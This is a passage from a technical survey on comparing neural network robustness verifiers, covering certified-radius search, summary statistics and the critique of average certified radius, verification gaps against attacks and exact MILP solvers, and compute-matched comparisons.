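For "y is below 3.5", linear propagation has a certified radius of 7/6, or about 1.167. A search between 0 and 2 first tests 1, where the bound is 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The proof then fails at 1.5 and 1.25, and succeeds at 1.125. After these four tests, the radius is known to lie between 1.125 and 1.25. The program should report 1.125, the largest radius it proved. Ten tests would narrow the range to about 0.002.

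The tolerance of the search is the width of its final range. Two verifiers whose radii differ by less than the tolerance can appear tied or a full step apart. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Rounding down to this grid can reduce a radius just under 0.013 by 15 percent, but a radius just under 0.151 by only about 1 percent. A tolerance proportional to the radius would keep the relative error similar for small and large radii.

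A dozen tests per input take little time with a fast incomplete verifier but may take hours with a complete one. Bosman and colleagues ran a branch-and-bound verifier on 12 fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one CPU hour per test. Eight tests are enough in theory to search 200 values, but an ordinary binary search took 12.7 on average, and up to 74, because some tests ran out of time or memory and the program had to try other radii. The search took an average of 2.8 CPU hours per image, whereas a comparison at one fixed radius would have taken at most one.

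Running tests at two radii in parallel cut the average waiting time from 2.7 to 1.9 hours, although it raised the computing time from 2.8 to 3.5 CPU hours. The program stops the test at the smaller radius if the larger one yields a proof, and stops the test at the larger radius if the smaller one yields a counterexample.

A test that times out gives neither a proof nor a counterexample. Suppose a verifier proves a property at 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009. Bosman and colleagues would report 0.003. This is a safe lower bound, but the exact radius could be anywhere up to 0.009, and a longer time limit might raise the reported figure without any change to the verifier. Dropping the input instead would bias the test set towards easy cases. In their main experiment, timeouts and similar failures affected 61 of 2,301 radii, or about 3 percent. These failures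 were more frequent on adversarially trained networks, and for CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images the researchers concluded that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable radii. A comparison should therefore state the time limit and how many of the radii depend on a timeout. The distance from each proved radius to the smallest one with a known counterexample limits how far the reported radius can be below the exact one.

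### When a larger region is easier to prove

Binary search assumes that if a proof fails at one radius, it also fails at every larger one. A complete verifier without timeouts satisfies this assumption because it fails only when a counterexample exists, and a counterexample in one region also lies in every larger region around the same input. Interval propagation satisfies it too, because shrinking the input region never widens the range computed for any neuron.

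Linear propagation with adaptive slopes can violate it. Let x range over [−r, r], and let

a = ReLU(x), f = ReLU(a − 1) − a + 1.

The output f is 1 − a if a is below 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is never negative and the property "f is above −0.5" holds at every radius. The verifier computes that a lies in [0, r] and that the second ReLU's input, a − 1, lies in [−1, r − 1]. If r is between 1 and 2, the negative part of this range is longer than the positive part, and the adaptive rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0. This gives f ≥ 0 − a + 1 ≥ 1 − r, which proves the property only for r below 1.5. If r is above 2, the rule sets the slope to 1, which gives f ≥ (a − 1) − a + 1 = 0, and the proof succeeds again.

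The verifier thus succeeds at radius 1.4, fails at 1.7 and succeeds at 3. A binary search that starts with a failure at 1.7 never tests larger radii and ends just below 1.5. Yet the proof at 3 covers every region inside it, including the one at 1.7. The two readings of the curve also disagree, because a direct count at radius 1.7 scores this instance as a failure, while its certified radius, the largest with a proof, is well above 1.7. To avoid the discrepancy, a program can test a few larger radii after each failure and count any proof that covers the radius in question.

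It is less clear how often real verifiers behave like this. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured a related effect in alpha-beta-CROWN, which optimises its slopes again whenever branch and bound splits a problem. A subproblem is easier than the problem it came from, so its certified bound should be at least as high. On five networks, this held for 96.6 to 99.9 percent of splits. These splits were on the signs of neurons' inputs and did not change the radius, but a search over radii also makes the verifier choose new slopes for each region, so we should expect a smaller region to occasionally get a lower bound than a larger one.

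Some methods come with a proof that the search is safe. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound how far the prediction of a noise-averaged regression model can move within radius R. With noise of standard deviation σ, a bound C on the variance of the unaveraged outputs under that noise, and a gradient of length G for the averaged prediction, the largest possible shift is

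√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G.

Neither term decreases as R grows, and their sum strictly increases. The shift therefore equals the user's tolerance at exactly one radius, which bisection finds.

### Mean, median and the whole distribution

Once a program has found a radius for every input, the mean is only one way to summarise the radii. Of verifiers A and B above, A has the higher median (1 versus 0.5), although B has the higher mean. The median doesn't change if B's longest radius grows from 3 to 300, whereas the mean rises from 1.125 to about 75. But the median also doesn't reflect real improvements on instances away from the middle.

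Bosman and colleagues argue for comparing the full set of radii, which they call a robustness distribution. They computed the distributions with complete verifiers to compare networks, so apart from timeouts and rounding, their radii are exact and describe the network alone. An incomplete verifier's radii also reflect the looseness of its bounds. Two complete verifiers that finish every test would give identical radii, so they have to be compared by running time.

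Their results show that the ranking of two networks can change with the radius, as it did for verifiers A and B. At radius 0.012, which many papers use, one of the MNIST networks was robust on 100 percent of its correctly classified training images and another on 93 percent. At 0.04, the first had fallen to 49 percent, and the second led with 66 percent. The second network also had the highest median radius of all 12.

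For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. With about 100 images per network, the test could easily have missed moderate departures. If the radii are log-normal, their mean is the median times exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. For s = 1, the mean is 65 percent larger than the median, because a minority of inputs with large radii pulls it up. Adversarially trained networks mostly did not follow this distribution, so the formula can't be assumed to hold.

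Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend summarising the distribution by a low quantile, such as the radius that 95 percent of correctly classified inputs reach. This reverses the fixed-radius comparison by fixing the percentage and measuring the radius. It suits a user who can tolerate a known rate of failures. It requires a fairly large test set, because only the most fragile few percent of inputs determine the result. In their experiments, they needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, or about 100 if they assumed log-normal radii. A low quantile may be useless for loose verifiers. If a verifier proves nothing for 10 percent of the inputs even at the smallest radius on the grid, its 5 percent quantile is zero however well it does on the rest.

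They also describe an earlier attempt to keep long radii from dominating the average by including only radii below a chosen limit. With this method, a better verifier can have a lower average. For example, if two inputs have radii of 0.5 and 0.9 and the limit is 1, the average is 0.7. If a better verifier raises 0.9 to 1.2, that input is excluded and the average falls to 0.5. Capping long radii at the limit instead of discarding them avoids this problem, and the resulting average is the area under the curve up to that limit. With a cap of 1, the mean for A is still 1 and the mean for B falls to 0.625.

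Even the full distribution doesn't show which input has which radius. If one verifier has radii of 1 and 2 on two inputs and another has 2 and 1, their curves are identical, although each certifies twice the other's radius on one input. Bosman and colleagues plotted each image's radius on one network against its radius on another, and the rank correlation on test images was as low as 0.13 for one pair of networks. The same plot can compare two verifiers on a single network. If every point lies on one side of the diagonal, one verifier was at least as good on every test input. The ratio of the two radii on each input is also useful, and it doesn't give large radii extra weight. In the two-input example, the ratio of the linear radius to the interval radius is 4/3 for all four properties.

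### The case against average certified radius

The sharpest criticism of the mean certified radius comes from work on randomised smoothing, a technique that classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common label. Its guarantee applies to this noise-averaged classifier and holds with high probability, not certainty. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies receives the most common label, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 1.28 at p = 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. In practice, the program uses a cautious lower estimate of p from N noisy copies, so a larger N permits a larger radius.

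*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that gives every input the same label can reach any average certified radius. All noisy copies of an image get the same label, so only the number of noise samples, N, limits the radius. Images that really have this label receive a very large radius, and the rest count as zero.

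They compare this constant classifier with one that correctly classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input. The comparison assumes two equally common classes and σ = 1.

| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90 percent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as N grows, and above 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead.

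Progress on easy inputs also raises the average far more than progress on hard ones. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. On a hard input, p would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 for the same gain of 0.7, and any improvement that leaves p below 0.5 does not increase the radius.

To test whether this bias matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately favors easy images. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the method discarded 42 percent of the training images as too hard but still achieved an average radius of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method. The table compares it with plain training on noisy images.

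| Training method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1 | at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 2.3% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 16.1% |

The average radius rose by 58 percent while the accuracy at radius 0 fell by 9.5 points. The new method is better at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but they object that the average makes a trade between small and large radii look like an overall improvement. In a survey of papers from 2020 to 2024, they identified ten that customised a model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on average radius, although their results did not improve at every radius.

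### What carries over to deterministic verifiers

The constant classifier is an even more extreme case for a deterministic verifier, which needs no noisy copies. Any reasonable verifier can prove that a network with constant outputs keeps its label at every radius, so only the largest radius in the search limits the mean certified radius. This is a good reason not to rank networks or training methods by mean radius, but it doesn't affect a comparison of verifiers on one fixed network, because every verifier gets the same radii on the constant classifier.

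A method such as interval propagation gives the same radius on each run, so it has nothing comparable to the dependence on N. In branch and bound, the time limit has a similar effect to N, because a longer limit can turn timeouts into proofs and lengthen some radii more than others. Mean radii from two complete verifiers may therefore change order with the time limit, much as the two classifiers did with the number of copies.

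The extreme sensitivity near p = 1 comes from Φ⁻¹ and is specific to smoothing. A deterministic certified radius is the radius at which the certified bound on the margin falls to zero. If the bound falls by s per unit of radius near that point, raising it by a small amount d increases the radius by about d/s. The interval bound in the two-input example falls by 4 per unit, so an improvement of 0.4 adds 0.1 to the radius. On an instance where the bound falls by only 0.4 per unit, the same improvement adds 1. A mean radius can therefore give most of its weight to instances whose bounds fall slowly, although this sensitivity need not grow without limit as it does in smoothing.

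Easy instances can still dominate the mean radius. In the example, switching from interval to linear propagation adds t/12 to each radius, which is 0.67 for "y is below 8" and 0.21 for "y is below 2.5". The relative improvement is the same, but the easiest property adds over three times as much to the mean as the hardest.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii, and they note that researchers working on deterministic certified training already do this. The advice suits verifiers too. If a user's application fixes the radius, it makes sense to compare certified accuracy at that radius. Otherwise it is better to compare the whole curves of certified accuracy against radius, and one verifier is clearly ahead only if its curve is never below the other's. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B at radius 1, users can see from the crossing point which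 verifier to choose for a given radius, which they can't learn from a difference in means.

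## How far is a bound from the truth, and what can stand in for the truth?

Two certified bounds on the same instance show which verifier is tighter, but not how much room for improvement the tighter one leaves. That depends on the smallest margin, which nobody knows for most large networks. The usual substitute is the attack bound. The verification gap is the distance between the certified bound and a reference value of this kind. With an attack bound as the reference, the gap has two parts:

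attack bound − certified bound = (attack bound − smallest margin) + (smallest margin − certified bound).

The first part is the attack's shortfall and the second is the verifier's looseness. Neither can be negative if the verifier is sound, but we can measure only their sum unless we know the exact answer.

For "y is below 3.5" in the two-input network, the smallest margin is 1.5 and linear propagation certifies 0.5. Suppose an attack stops at an input where y = 1.8. The attack bound is then 1.7 and the measured gap is 1.2, of which 1.0 is the verifier's looseness and 0.2 the attack's shortfall. Someone who knows only the two bounds can't tell how much of the gap comes from each. But neither part can be larger than the gap, so a small gap shows that both bounds are close to the exact value.

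### The share of the gap closed

One way to describe progress is by the share of a baseline's gap that a better verifier closes. If the baseline certifies b, the better verifier certifies c and the reference value is R, then

share closed = (c − b) / (R − b).

Interval propagation certifies −0.5 in the example, so linear propagation improves on it by 1.0. The table shows what share of the interval gap this improvement closes for each reference. In the last row, a MILP solver timed out after proving only that the margin is at least 1.0.

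| Reference | Value | Linear gap | Interval gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Attack that stops at y = 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 45% |
| Attack that stops at y = 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Unfinished MILP | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% |

The percentages vary with the reference, but the difference between the two certified bounds is 1.0 in every row because it doesn't depend on the reference. A weak attack makes the percentage too small, and a reference below the exact answer makes it too large. With one reference on each side of the exact answer, the true percentage must lie between the two results, here between 45 and 67 percent.

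The choice of reference can change which of two verifiers closes more of the gap on average over several instances, though not on any single instance. Suppose the baseline certifies 0 on two instances and the smallest margin is 1 on both. Verifier A certifies 0.6 and 0.2, and verifier B certifies 0.3 and 0.4. Measured against the exact minimums, A closes 40 percent of the gap on average and B closes 35 percent. If the reference instead comes from an attack that finds the exact minimum on the second instance but only reaches a margin of 2 on the first, A's average falls to 25 percent and B's to 27.5 percent. The average certified bounds don't depend on the reference, and A's remains higher, at 0.4 compared with 0.35 for B.

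### The convex relaxation barrier experiments

In 2019, Salman and colleagues ran the best-known measurements of the verification gap, testing how close the best layer-by-layer linear program, the limit set by their convex relaxation barrier, comes to the truth in practice. They compared three verifiers. LP-GREEDY uses linear propagation throughout. LP-LAST takes its intermediate bounds from LP-GREEDY but solves a linear program for the final margin. LP-ALL also solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to find its lower and upper bounds, and so reaches the limit. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

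The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists within the radius. Counterexamples from PGD attacks give a lower limit on this error, and each verifier gives an upper limit of 100 percent minus its certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues also ran a MILP solver for up to 3,600 seconds. Its result is a range where it left images undecided.

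The table shows some of the results for MLP-B, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The last column gives the share of LP-GREEDY's gap that LP-ALL closes, calculated from the paper's figures against each end of the MILP range.

| Training | Radius | PGD | MILP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (ADV) | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 36–44% |
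| Adversarial (ADV) | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 18–26% |
| Normal (NOR) | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% | 3–27% |
| Certified (LPD) | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 28% |
| Certified (LPD) | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 95% |

For ADV-MLP-B at radius 0.1, LP-ALL lowers the upper limit on robust error by 9.75 points. The exact robust error is between 16.25 and 34.37 percent, so LP-ALL closes 18 to 26 percent of the gap between the original limit and the exact error. Most of the gap remains either way, which supports the paper's conclusion that solving the linear program exactly doesn't help much. For the normally trained network at radius 0.05, the solver left about 41 percent of the images undecided. The share of the gap closed could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 27 percent, a range too wide to be of much use.

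MILP settled every image on the LPD networks, which were easier to certify because they were trained with LP-GREEDY's own relaxation. With these exact answers, we can split the gap between LP-ALL's upper limit and the PGD result into the attack's shortfall and LP-ALL's looseness. At radius 0.1, the gap is 3.85 points, and the attack's shortfall accounts for 1.06 of them. At radius 0.3, the gap is 2.88 points, of which 2.56 are the attack's shortfall and only 0.32 are LP-ALL's looseness. Measured against PGD at this radius, LP-ALL appears to close 70 percent of LP-GREEDY's gap, but it closes 95 percent when measured against the exact answer.

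The paper's general conclusion therefore doesn't hold in relative terms for LPD-MLP-B at large radii. Salman and colleagues acknowledge the large relative improvement but point out that it is only 4 to 7 points, on networks whose robust error is already high. At radius 0.3, the network misclassifies 39 percent of even the unmodified test images.

### The same gap measured in radii

A second experiment compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which PGD finds a counterexample. This PGD radius can't be smaller than the exact one. LP-ALL takes so much computation that Salman and colleagues used only ten images from each dataset. They defined the percentage gap as

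(PGD radius − certified radius) / PGD radius,

and reported the median over the ten images. On MNIST, the PGD radii were about 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones for normally and adversarially trained networks, and less than about 1.5 times as large for LPD networks. On CIFAR-10 the factor was roughly 1.5 to 2. The upper limit of 5 fits LP-ALL, but LP-GREEDY's median gap reached 85 percent on one MNIST network, which corresponds to a factor of about 6.5.

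On a small convolutional MNIST network with normal training, the mean radius was 0.0150 for LP-GREEDY, 0.0163 for LP-LAST, 0.0189 for LP-ALL and 0.0527 for PGD. LP-ALL's mean radius is 26 percent larger than LP-GREEDY's, but the median gap falls only from 69 to 61 percent.

These percentages also include the attack's shortfall. In the two-input network with inputs in [−r, r], the exact radius for "y is below 3.5" is 1.75, and linear propagation certifies 1.17. An attack that always reaches 90 percent of the maximum y finds y = 1.8r, so it first violates the property at a radius of 1.94. The measured gap is therefore 40 percent instead of the true 33 percent.

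The precision of the search limits how well the experiment can measure small differences. Salman and colleagues searched for the LP-GREEDY radius with a tolerance of 0.00001, but for LP-LAST and LP-ALL the tolerance was 5 percent of the LP-GREEDY radius. For four of the MNIST networks, LP-ALL's mean radius is exactly 5 percent larger than LP-GREEDY's, which seems to reflect the size of the search step. On one untrained CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST has a smaller mean radius than LP-GREEDY, which should be impossible because it uses the same intermediate bounds and solves the last step exactly. The difference is a little under 5 percent, so the coarse search is the likely cause. Errors of this size hardly affect the finding of a gap of a factor of 2 or more, but they make the comparison between LP-LAST and LP-ALL unreliable.

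### What later verifiers changed

The barrier applies only to layer-by-layer relaxations, so semidefinite relaxations, multi-neuron relaxations and branch and bound can all close more of the gap.

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, tested the same three kinds of MLP-B network. Their method starts from the semidefinite relaxation, which optimises over a matrix with a row and a column for every input and neuron. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, this matrix has about a million entries. They restrict the matrix to a low rank (at most 10 in the experiments) so that a much smaller matrix can represent it.

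This restriction makes the problem nonconvex, and a solver may stop at a point that isn't the true minimum. Chiu and Zhang therefore take the certified bound from the dual problem, where any permitted values of the variables give a valid lower bound. A poor solution loosens the bound but leaves it sound. The stronger version of their verifier, BM-Full, also uses the intermediate bounds from LP-ALL.

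The comparison of verifiers used 1,000 MNIST images, with a 300-second timeout for alpha-beta-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier. The table shows how many images each verifier proved robust. The last column counts the images for which PGD found no counterexample.

| Training | Radius | LP-ALL | alpha-beta-CROWN | BM-Full | PGD upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 209 | 672 | 762 | 774 |
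| Adversarial | 1.5 | 11 | 248 | 411 | 471 |
| Certified | 1.0 | 411 | 641 | 730 | 755 |
| Normal | 0.7 | 37 | 124 | 381 | 485 |

On the adversarially trained network, alpha-beta-CROWN closed 82 percent of LP-ALL's gap at radius 1.0 and 52 percent at radius 1.5. BM-Full closed 98 and 87 percent. So on these small networks, verifiers outside the barrier left far less of the gap open than the best linear program did. The counts can't be compared directly with the robust errors from 2019, because the radii here are Euclidean and limit the combined change to all pixels, while the 2019 experiments limited the change to each pixel separately. The counts also date from 2023 and don't describe current versions of alpha-beta-CROWN.

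A tight verifier and a strong attack can together stand in for an exact answer. In the first row, the true number of robust images must lie between 762 and 774. Alpha-beta-CROWN closes 82 to 84 percent of the gap, depending on which end of this range is the reference, so the choice hardly matters. On the normally trained network at radius 0.7, the range is 381 to 485, and alpha-beta-CROWN closes 19 to 25 percent of the gap. However, BM-Full can't be its own reference, because it would then close 100 percent of the gap by definition.

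### Plotting both bounds against radius

Chiu and Zhang also plotted the average PGD bound on the margin and each verifier's average certified bound over a wide range of radii. The two-input network shows how to read such a plot. For "y is below 3.5" with inputs in [−r, r], the curves are straight lines:

| Curve | Margin at radius r | Radius where it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that reaches 90 percent of the maximum | 3.5 − 1.8r | 1.94 |
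| Exact | 3.5 − 2r | 1.75 |
| Linear propagation | 3.5 − 3r | 1.17 |
| Interval propagation | 3.5 − 4r | 0.88 |

The vertical distance between the attack line and a certified line is the verification gap at that radius. For linear propagation this gap is 1.2r, so it grows in proportion to the radius. The horizontal distance between the points where the two lines reach zero is the gap in radii. The plot also shows whether a verifier's bound worsens gradually or suddenly at some radius.

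Chiu and Zhang argue that a bound needs to be tight only while the PGD bound is positive. At radius 2 in the example, the linear gap is 2.4, but the attack bound is −0.1, so the property is false and no improvement in the verifier could prove it. Averaging the gap over all radii would give a lot of weight to radii where tightness no longer matters.

Their curves average 90 margins, one for each of the nine wrong classes of ten images. This average is suitable for comparing bounds, but it can hide failures. If a verifier certifies a margin of 1 against eight wrong classes and −1 against the ninth, the average is 0.78, but the image is still unverified. The point where an average curve crosses zero is therefore not the average certified radius of the images.

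### How close do attacks come to the exact minimum?

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by an attack with the smallest possible ones. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and paired each of ten images with each of its nine wrong labels. For each of the 90 pairs, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for the nearest input that the network assigns the wrong label. They then ran a binary search for nearer inputs with Reluplex, an early complete verifier, until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

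Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches in the experiment that limited the largest change to any pixel, and in those 38 the exact distance was on average 11.6 percent shorter than the distance the attack found. On a second network, which Carlini and colleagues had trained adversarially, Reluplex finished 81 searches and the average was again 11.6 percent. They concluded that such attacks come close to the optimum, but they also found many cases where the exact distance was 30 or 40 percent shorter.

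When the attack had a large error for one wrong label, it often had large errors for other wrong labels on the same image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact examples were 21 to 47 percent better than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues traced such failures to gradient descent, which initially moved away from the nearest counterexample and ended in a worse local minimum. Starting from random nearby points did not help much, so extra restarts may not make an attack a reliable reference on the images where it fails.

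*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise reported that existing attacks sometimes greatly overestimated the smallest distance to a counterexample. More recent evidence is mostly encouraging. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared the distance to the nearest counterexample found by a pool of attacks with the exact distance from MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier. The two distances differed by less than 1/255 on about 80 percent of MNIST instances and 98 percent of CIFAR-10 instances.

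The higher figure for CIFAR-10 doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks had a smaller relative error there. A difference of 1/255, or about 0.004, is small compared with a distance of 0.1 but not with one of 0.005. Salman and colleagues found average PGD radii between 0.011 and 0.022 on their normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, so an error of 0.004 would be a large fraction of the radius. When the gap is a percentage, the attack's relative error is more useful than its absolute error.

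*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* also found a strong linear relation between attack distances and exact distances, and suggests using it to correct the attack's overestimates. This may give a better estimate of the average distance, but a corrected value is a prediction and no longer an upper limit. It can fall below the exact radius, and even below a valid certified radius, which would make the measured gap negative. It is safer to run several attacks and take the lowest margin or shortest distance that any of them finds. The result is still a valid attack bound, and it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack.

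### Exact solvers as references

An exact solver, if it finishes, finds the true worst case, which an attack can miss. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the source of the MILP method that Salman and colleagues used, formulates two problems. The first is to determine whether the region contains a counterexample, and solving it for every test image gives the exact robust error. The second is to find the nearest counterexample, which gives the exact radius. Neither gives the smallest margin over a fixed region, so comparing margins requires solving for that separately.

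The difference between deciding a property and finding its exact margin matters for branch and bound, a newer source of exact answers. A verifier that only has to decide a property can stop as soon as its bound passes zero. For "y is below 3.5", linear propagation certifies a margin of 0.5 before any splitting, so the verifier can stop without finding the exact margin, which is 1.5. To find the exact value, it has to keep splitting after the proof or run a binary search over thresholds such as "y is below 2.5" and "y is below 2.1". Verdicts alone are enough to compute exact certified accuracy, and also exact radii if the program tests many radii.

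An image that is still undecided when a solver times out may be robust, so counting every such image as vulnerable would be wrong. On the normally trained network at radius 0.7, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 124 images robust and BM-Full proved 381. At least 257 of the images that alpha-beta-CROWN failed to prove were therefore robust.

Even a finished MILP run is exact only up to the solver's numerical tolerances, because solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept constraints that hold approximately. The binary variable for an inactive ReLU should be 0, but a solver might accept 0.00001. The usual encoding limits the neuron's output to u times this variable, where u is the upper end of the neuron's input range. With u = 1,000, a neuron that should be off could output 0.01. An error of this size is harmless if the margin is 1.5, but it could reverse the verdict if the margin is 0.005. Tighter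 intermediate bounds reduce u and therefore the possible error. Running the network on the input that the solver returns also helps, because the margin there is a valid attack bound whatever the tolerance.

A solver can also give an exact answer for a larger set of inputs than the one of interest. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) verified a network that estimates a camera's position from a picture of a road. They divided the possible positions into 960,000 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of every pixel and used MILP to bound the network's output over all images with pixels in those ranges. They proved that the error in the sideways position is at most 12.66 units, on a road about 100 units wide. The largest error they found by sampling camera positions was 9.12 units.

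MILP bounded the network itself exactly, so the difference has other causes. Sampling may have missed the worst position, and most combinations of pixel values within the ranges don't correspond to any picture the camera could take. Yang and Rinard also compare the whole range of outputs in a cell with the whole range of true positions, which gives a positive error bound even for a perfect network. This last effect can add at most 0.1, because the cells are 0.1 units wide. Smaller cells gave tighter bounds with the same verifier and network.

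Yang and Rinard describe the gap between the largest error bound and the largest sampled error as the maximum possible improvement in the bound, which is correct because a sampled error can't exceed the true maximum. But the two maxima may come from different cells, so they also compared the bound with the sampled error within each cell. That gap was below 1.41 units for 99 percent of the positions.

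### When only finished runs count

As with certified radii, leaving out the instances on which the exact solver timed out favors easy ones. Relaxations are often tight on these too, so the comparison can hide the cases where a relaxation is loosest. Among the MLP-B networks, for example, MILP settled every image only for those trained with LPD, and there LP-ALL's robust error was 0.3 to 2.8 points above the exact value. On ADV-MLP-B at radius 0.1, where MILP did not finish, LP-ALL's robust error was at least 27 points too high.

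Carlini and colleagues' study shows how much the selection can matter. They reported averages for the finished searches alone and for all 90, using the shortest distance found so far whenever Reluplex timed out.

| Network and runs | Attack's average distance | Reluplex's average distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal, all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
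| Adversarial, 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

For the normally trained network, the finished searches had much shorter distances than the full set. The two averages imply an improvement of only about 2 percent on the 52 unfinished searches. The attack may still have been far from optimal on those, because Reluplex ran out of time before finding the exact distance. The 6.0 percent is therefore a lower limit on the attack's average shortfall over all 90 pairs, and the 11.6 percent describes only the 38 that finished.

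Selection can distort a comparison between two networks even more. On the 35 pairs of images and labels that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average exact distance was 0.165 with adversarial training and 0.039 without it, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues correctly used this figure. Averaging all the finished searches for each network gives 0.193 and 0.038, a factor of 5.1, but those averages cover different pairs. Two verifiers with different sets of finished runs also need to be compared on the instances both finished, although these may still be easier than the rest.

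Leaving out failed attacks causes the opposite error. Zhang and Frank compared certified radii for a noise-averaged regression model with radii found by PGD. On 82 of 100 images, the PGD radius was on average 3.41 times the certified one. They excluded the other 18 because PGD found no bad enough input within the search limit of 5.0. The excluded ratios must be large, since the average certified radius was only about 0.15. If the excluded images had certified radii of about 0.2, their ratios would be at least 25, and including them would more than double the average.

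The median can include such cases without their exact values, as long as each of the 18 ratios is known to lie above the middle of the distribution. The median of all 100 is then somewhat higher than the median of the measured 82, but still falls among the measured values. For unfinished exact runs, one can similarly keep every instance and carry both ends of its range through the calculation, as with the 18 to 26 percent for ADV-MLP-B.

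## How should tightness be compared when verifiers need different amounts of time?

Many verifiers improve their bounds for as long as they run, so a comparison has to fix how much computation each one may use. Usually, either each verifier solves its relaxation exactly, however long that takes, or all verifiers get the same running time, number of iterations or amount of money. The choice can change which verifier's bounds look tighter.

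### One pair of methods, four comparisons

Suppose methods P and Q both bound the margin for "y is below 3.5" in the two-input network. P uses the triangle relaxation, whose best possible bound is 0.5, and Q uses the two-neuron relaxation, whose best is 1.5. Both work step by step, and we'll assume that after k iterations they certify

P: 0.5 − 2/k, Q: 1.5 − 6/k.

An iteration takes 0.1 seconds for P and 0.5 seconds for Q. P's machine costs six times as much per second as Q's.

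| Comparison | P | Q | Tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation solved exactly | 0.5 | 1.5 | Q |
| 10 iterations each | 0.3 | 0.9 | Q |
| 1 second each | 0.3 | −1.5 | P |
| Equal spending (1 second of P, 6 seconds of Q) | 0.3 | 1.0 | Q |

The exact optimum matters most to a theorist. It is a property of the relaxation, so it doesn't depend on the computer or the code. But a practical method may return a much looser bound. For example, the fast propagation method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues comes from a relaxation tighter than the triangle. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that the method handles only two of that relaxation's constraints per neuron at once, so its bounds may be looser than those of the triangle program.

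Comparing bounds after the same number of iterations is useful to someone designing an algorithm, for instance to compare two step-size rules in the same solver. A user with a deadline needs a comparison at equal time, while a user with thousands of properties to verify on a fixed budget needs one at equal cost.

### Why iteration counts mislead

Iteration counts don't depend on how fast the computer is, but comparing two methods at the same iteration count is fair only if an iteration takes about the same amount of computation in both. In the example, ten iterations take one second with P and five seconds with Q.

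De Palma and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared dual solvers, which adjust a set of multipliers and have a valid bound at every step. Two of their solvers, BDD+ and Big-M, work on the triangle relaxation. Inside branch and bound, they ran BDD+ for 100 iterations and Big-M for 180, because these took roughly the same time. Running both for 100 iterations would have given BDD+ about 1.8 times as much time.

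The time per iteration can also change during a run. De Palma and colleagues' Active Set solver works on the tighter relaxation, which can have exponentially many constraints. It starts from the triangle relaxation and adds a few violated constraints at intervals. Compared with 600 iterations, 1,050 took about twice as long and 1,650 took about four times as long. The time grew faster than the number of iterations, probably because later iterations had more constraints to process.

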